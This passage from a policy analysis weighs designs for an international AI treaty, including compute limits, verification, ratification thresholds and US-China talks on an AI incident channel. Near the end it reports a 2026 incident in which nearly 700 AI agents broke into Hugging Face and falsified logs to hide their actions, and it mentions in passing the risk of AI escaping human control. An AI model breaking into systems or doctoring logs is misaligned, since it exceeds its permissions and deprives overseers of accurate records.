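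Even at the slower rate, task length would double more than four times in the 30 months that governments needed for the Montreal Protocol, the fastest case. It would grow from two days to about eight weeks. It would therefore be risky to adopt a convention with no limits and count on a protocol arriving before the technology had changed a great deal.

Timing is less helpful for choosing between a narrow treaty and a framework that already contains limits. Governments have to negotiate and ratify both, and a narrow treaty with a fixed threshold could be out of date by the time it enters into force.

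### Few developers, but many affected states

The small number of leading developers is a reason to start with a narrow deal. Most are American or Chinese companies, and Finke puts the best Chinese models about seven months behind the American ones. Two governments could therefore cover most of the immediate risk, much as a few governments could deal with most producers of CFCs. But a two-country deal might not be enough for long. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a study of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb, which concluded that key ideas would leak even with that level of security. A narrow treaty therefore needs a way to bring in countries that catch up.

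AI's military value makes any agreement harder to reach. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have created an international body to control dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. According to one of the studies Hatz reviews, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries getting the bomb. China would have the same objection as the Soviet Union to a treaty that fixed countries' current ranking in AI.

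AI's military value is also, on balance, a reason to prefer a narrow agreement among the countries with the most advanced systems. Only they can offer one another restraint, and broad conventions tend to exclude defence, as the Council of Europe's AI convention does.

A narrow deal is also easier to verify, because inspectors can count chips and data centres more easily than they can check a general promise to develop AI safely. Trained models are harder to track than nuclear material, because they are files that people can copy rather than a physical substance that inspectors can detect. Researchers have proposed hardware that would let each party halt another party's AI systems if that party broke the rules. Finke does not assume that such hardware will exist, so in his scenario governments would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The Paris Agreement and the first sulphur protocol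 give little reason to think that concern for reputation is enough when the stakes are high.

The possibility of irreversible harm is another reason to put limits first. A framework convention lets governments postpone decisions while they learn, but this works only if they can still act later. If governments cut sulphur emissions too late, many lakes will still slowly recover. If an AI system escaped human control, they might not be able to correct the mistake. How much weight this deserves depends on how likely such an outcome is, and experts disagree widely about that. Even a small chance is a reason not to leave every limit to a later protocol.

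The best argument for a framework is that poorer countries want a share of AI's benefits. Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite figures showing that about 37 per cent of people in Africa use the internet, compared with up to 91 per cent in Europe. African governments may see little reason to join a treaty that only restricts a technology many of their citizens cannot yet use. They also have a claim to a say in how AI is governed, since an uncontrolled system could harm their people wherever it was built. Cass-Beggs and colleagues add that countries are more likely to agree to share gains, and to do so, if they commit before the gains appear. The annexes to the climate convention support this point, because countries that had grown rich could refuse new duties.

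Most of these features favour a narrow deal on safety first, but other countries will want a broader treaty. Governments could start the two separately, with the leading AI states agreeing on a safety limit and a wider convention covering access and benefits. The leading states might then get what they wanted from the first deal and lose interest in the second. Developing countries refused to leave benefits until later in the Pandemic Agreement, which no country can sign until the annex on sharing benefits is ready.

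### Designing around known failures

A limit on computation would need an adjustment procedure like the Montreal Protocol's, which requires no new ratification. As algorithms improve, developers need less computation to train an equally capable model. If the amount halved every year, it would fall to 1/256 of its starting level in the eight years that the Kyoto Protocol's Doha Amendment took to enter into force. An unchanged threshold would then cover almost none of the models it was meant to cover. Scholefield and colleagues note proposals for annual reviews and one for revision every couple of months.

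Voting on adjustments would be contentious. If each state had one vote, countries with no AI industry could restrict the few that have one. Requiring both the United States and China to agree would give each a veto. The Montreal Protocol requires separate majorities of developed and developing countries. A similar rule might be acceptable if the treaty also limited how much a single adjustment could change.

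The treaty could be written to take effect only once countries with a certain share of the world's AI computing power had ratified it. This would reassure a government that feared being bound while its rival stayed out, but only if the threshold were high enough. Suppose one country has 50 per cent, a second has 20 per cent and all others share the remaining 30 per cent. The threshold would have to exceed 80 per cent to ensure that neither of the two largest could be bound without the other.

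- With a threshold of 55 per cent, the treaty cannot take effect without the largest country, but it can without the second.
- With a threshold of 85 per cent, it needs both, but any group of smaller countries with more than 15 per cent can also block it.

Naming the two countries in the treaty would prevent smaller countries from gaining the kind of leverage Russia had over the Kyoto Protocol. Governments would also have to reveal how much computing power they have, which their armed forces might resist.

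Letting the limit expire after five years, as Finke proposes, would make the treaty easier to join because no government would have to accept a permanent limit. But a party that wanted the limit gone could refuse to agree on new conditions or an extension. Kyoto's targets had the same weakness. Developers could also prepare during the final year to train much larger models as soon as the limit ended. A safer rule would keep the limit in force until the parties changed it and require a review every year. If the United States or China would join only with an expiry date, a treaty that lapses after five years would probably still be better than none.

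The last tool is an incentive to join. Under "Chips for Peace", a proposal in Hatz's review, participating states would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits and together restrict the supply of chips and other inputs to countries that stayed out. Another proposal, described by Scholefield and colleagues, would certify states that met international standards and require them to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. These measures resemble the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions and could put real pressure on countries that depend on imported chips or models. They would have little effect on the United States, which designs most of the advanced chips. They would also deepen resentment if poor countries saw the treaty as a club for rich ones, as critics have long said of the nuclear regime.

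Villalobos and Maas say research has shown that economic incentives make treaties more effective, but the study they cite, by Hoffman and colleagues, found only an association with enforcement.

### Where diplomacy stands

Some researchers think any new treaty is out of reach for now. Their alternative, as Scholefield and colleagues describe it, is a loose collection of voluntary codes, technical standards, summits and expert bodies that could prepare the way for binding rules later. Recent diplomacy fits this description fairly well.

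In the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement adopted in 2024, United Nations members promised to create a scientific panel on AI. A later General Assembly resolution set the terms of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue gives governments a place to discuss it, but neither can adopt binding rules. Before any convention exists, they could do some of the preparatory work that joint monitoring did for the acid rain talks.

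China wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. So does the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, whose report also criticises export controls and calls for developing countries to have more say. The American government has put more effort into direct talks with China.

TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to begin a dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep advanced models away from non-state groups, meaning an arrangement between the two governments rather than a treaty.

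In September 2026, the US and Chinese leaders agreed at the White House to continue the talks and open a channel for AI incidents. Trump calls the technology "super intelligence", but Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China said only that it "respects" the American wording. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent said the talks could cover both AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons.

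The White House announcement of the channel gave no starting date and did not define which incidents would count or what each side would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes. On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said Trump and Xi would take the dialogue further at a meeting planned for later that month in Shenzhen.

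Exchanging test methods may prove harder than sending warnings that a system has gone wrong, because a warning reveals much less. One study in Hatz's review looked at past American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. It found that sharing complex safety technology required close technical work and a good deal of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets.

Neither the US nor China has accepted a limit on what it may build. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A binding treaty would also have to pass the Senate. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most that US-China relations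 allow. He thinks China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up, which makes both sides wary.

The channel could become more useful than its vague terms suggest. In 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide their actions. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that this kind of unauthorised access would be a likely reason to use the channel. He added that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which ones to share. Even a hotline may therefore depend on binding domestic rules of a kind that Trump has been reluctant to adopt.
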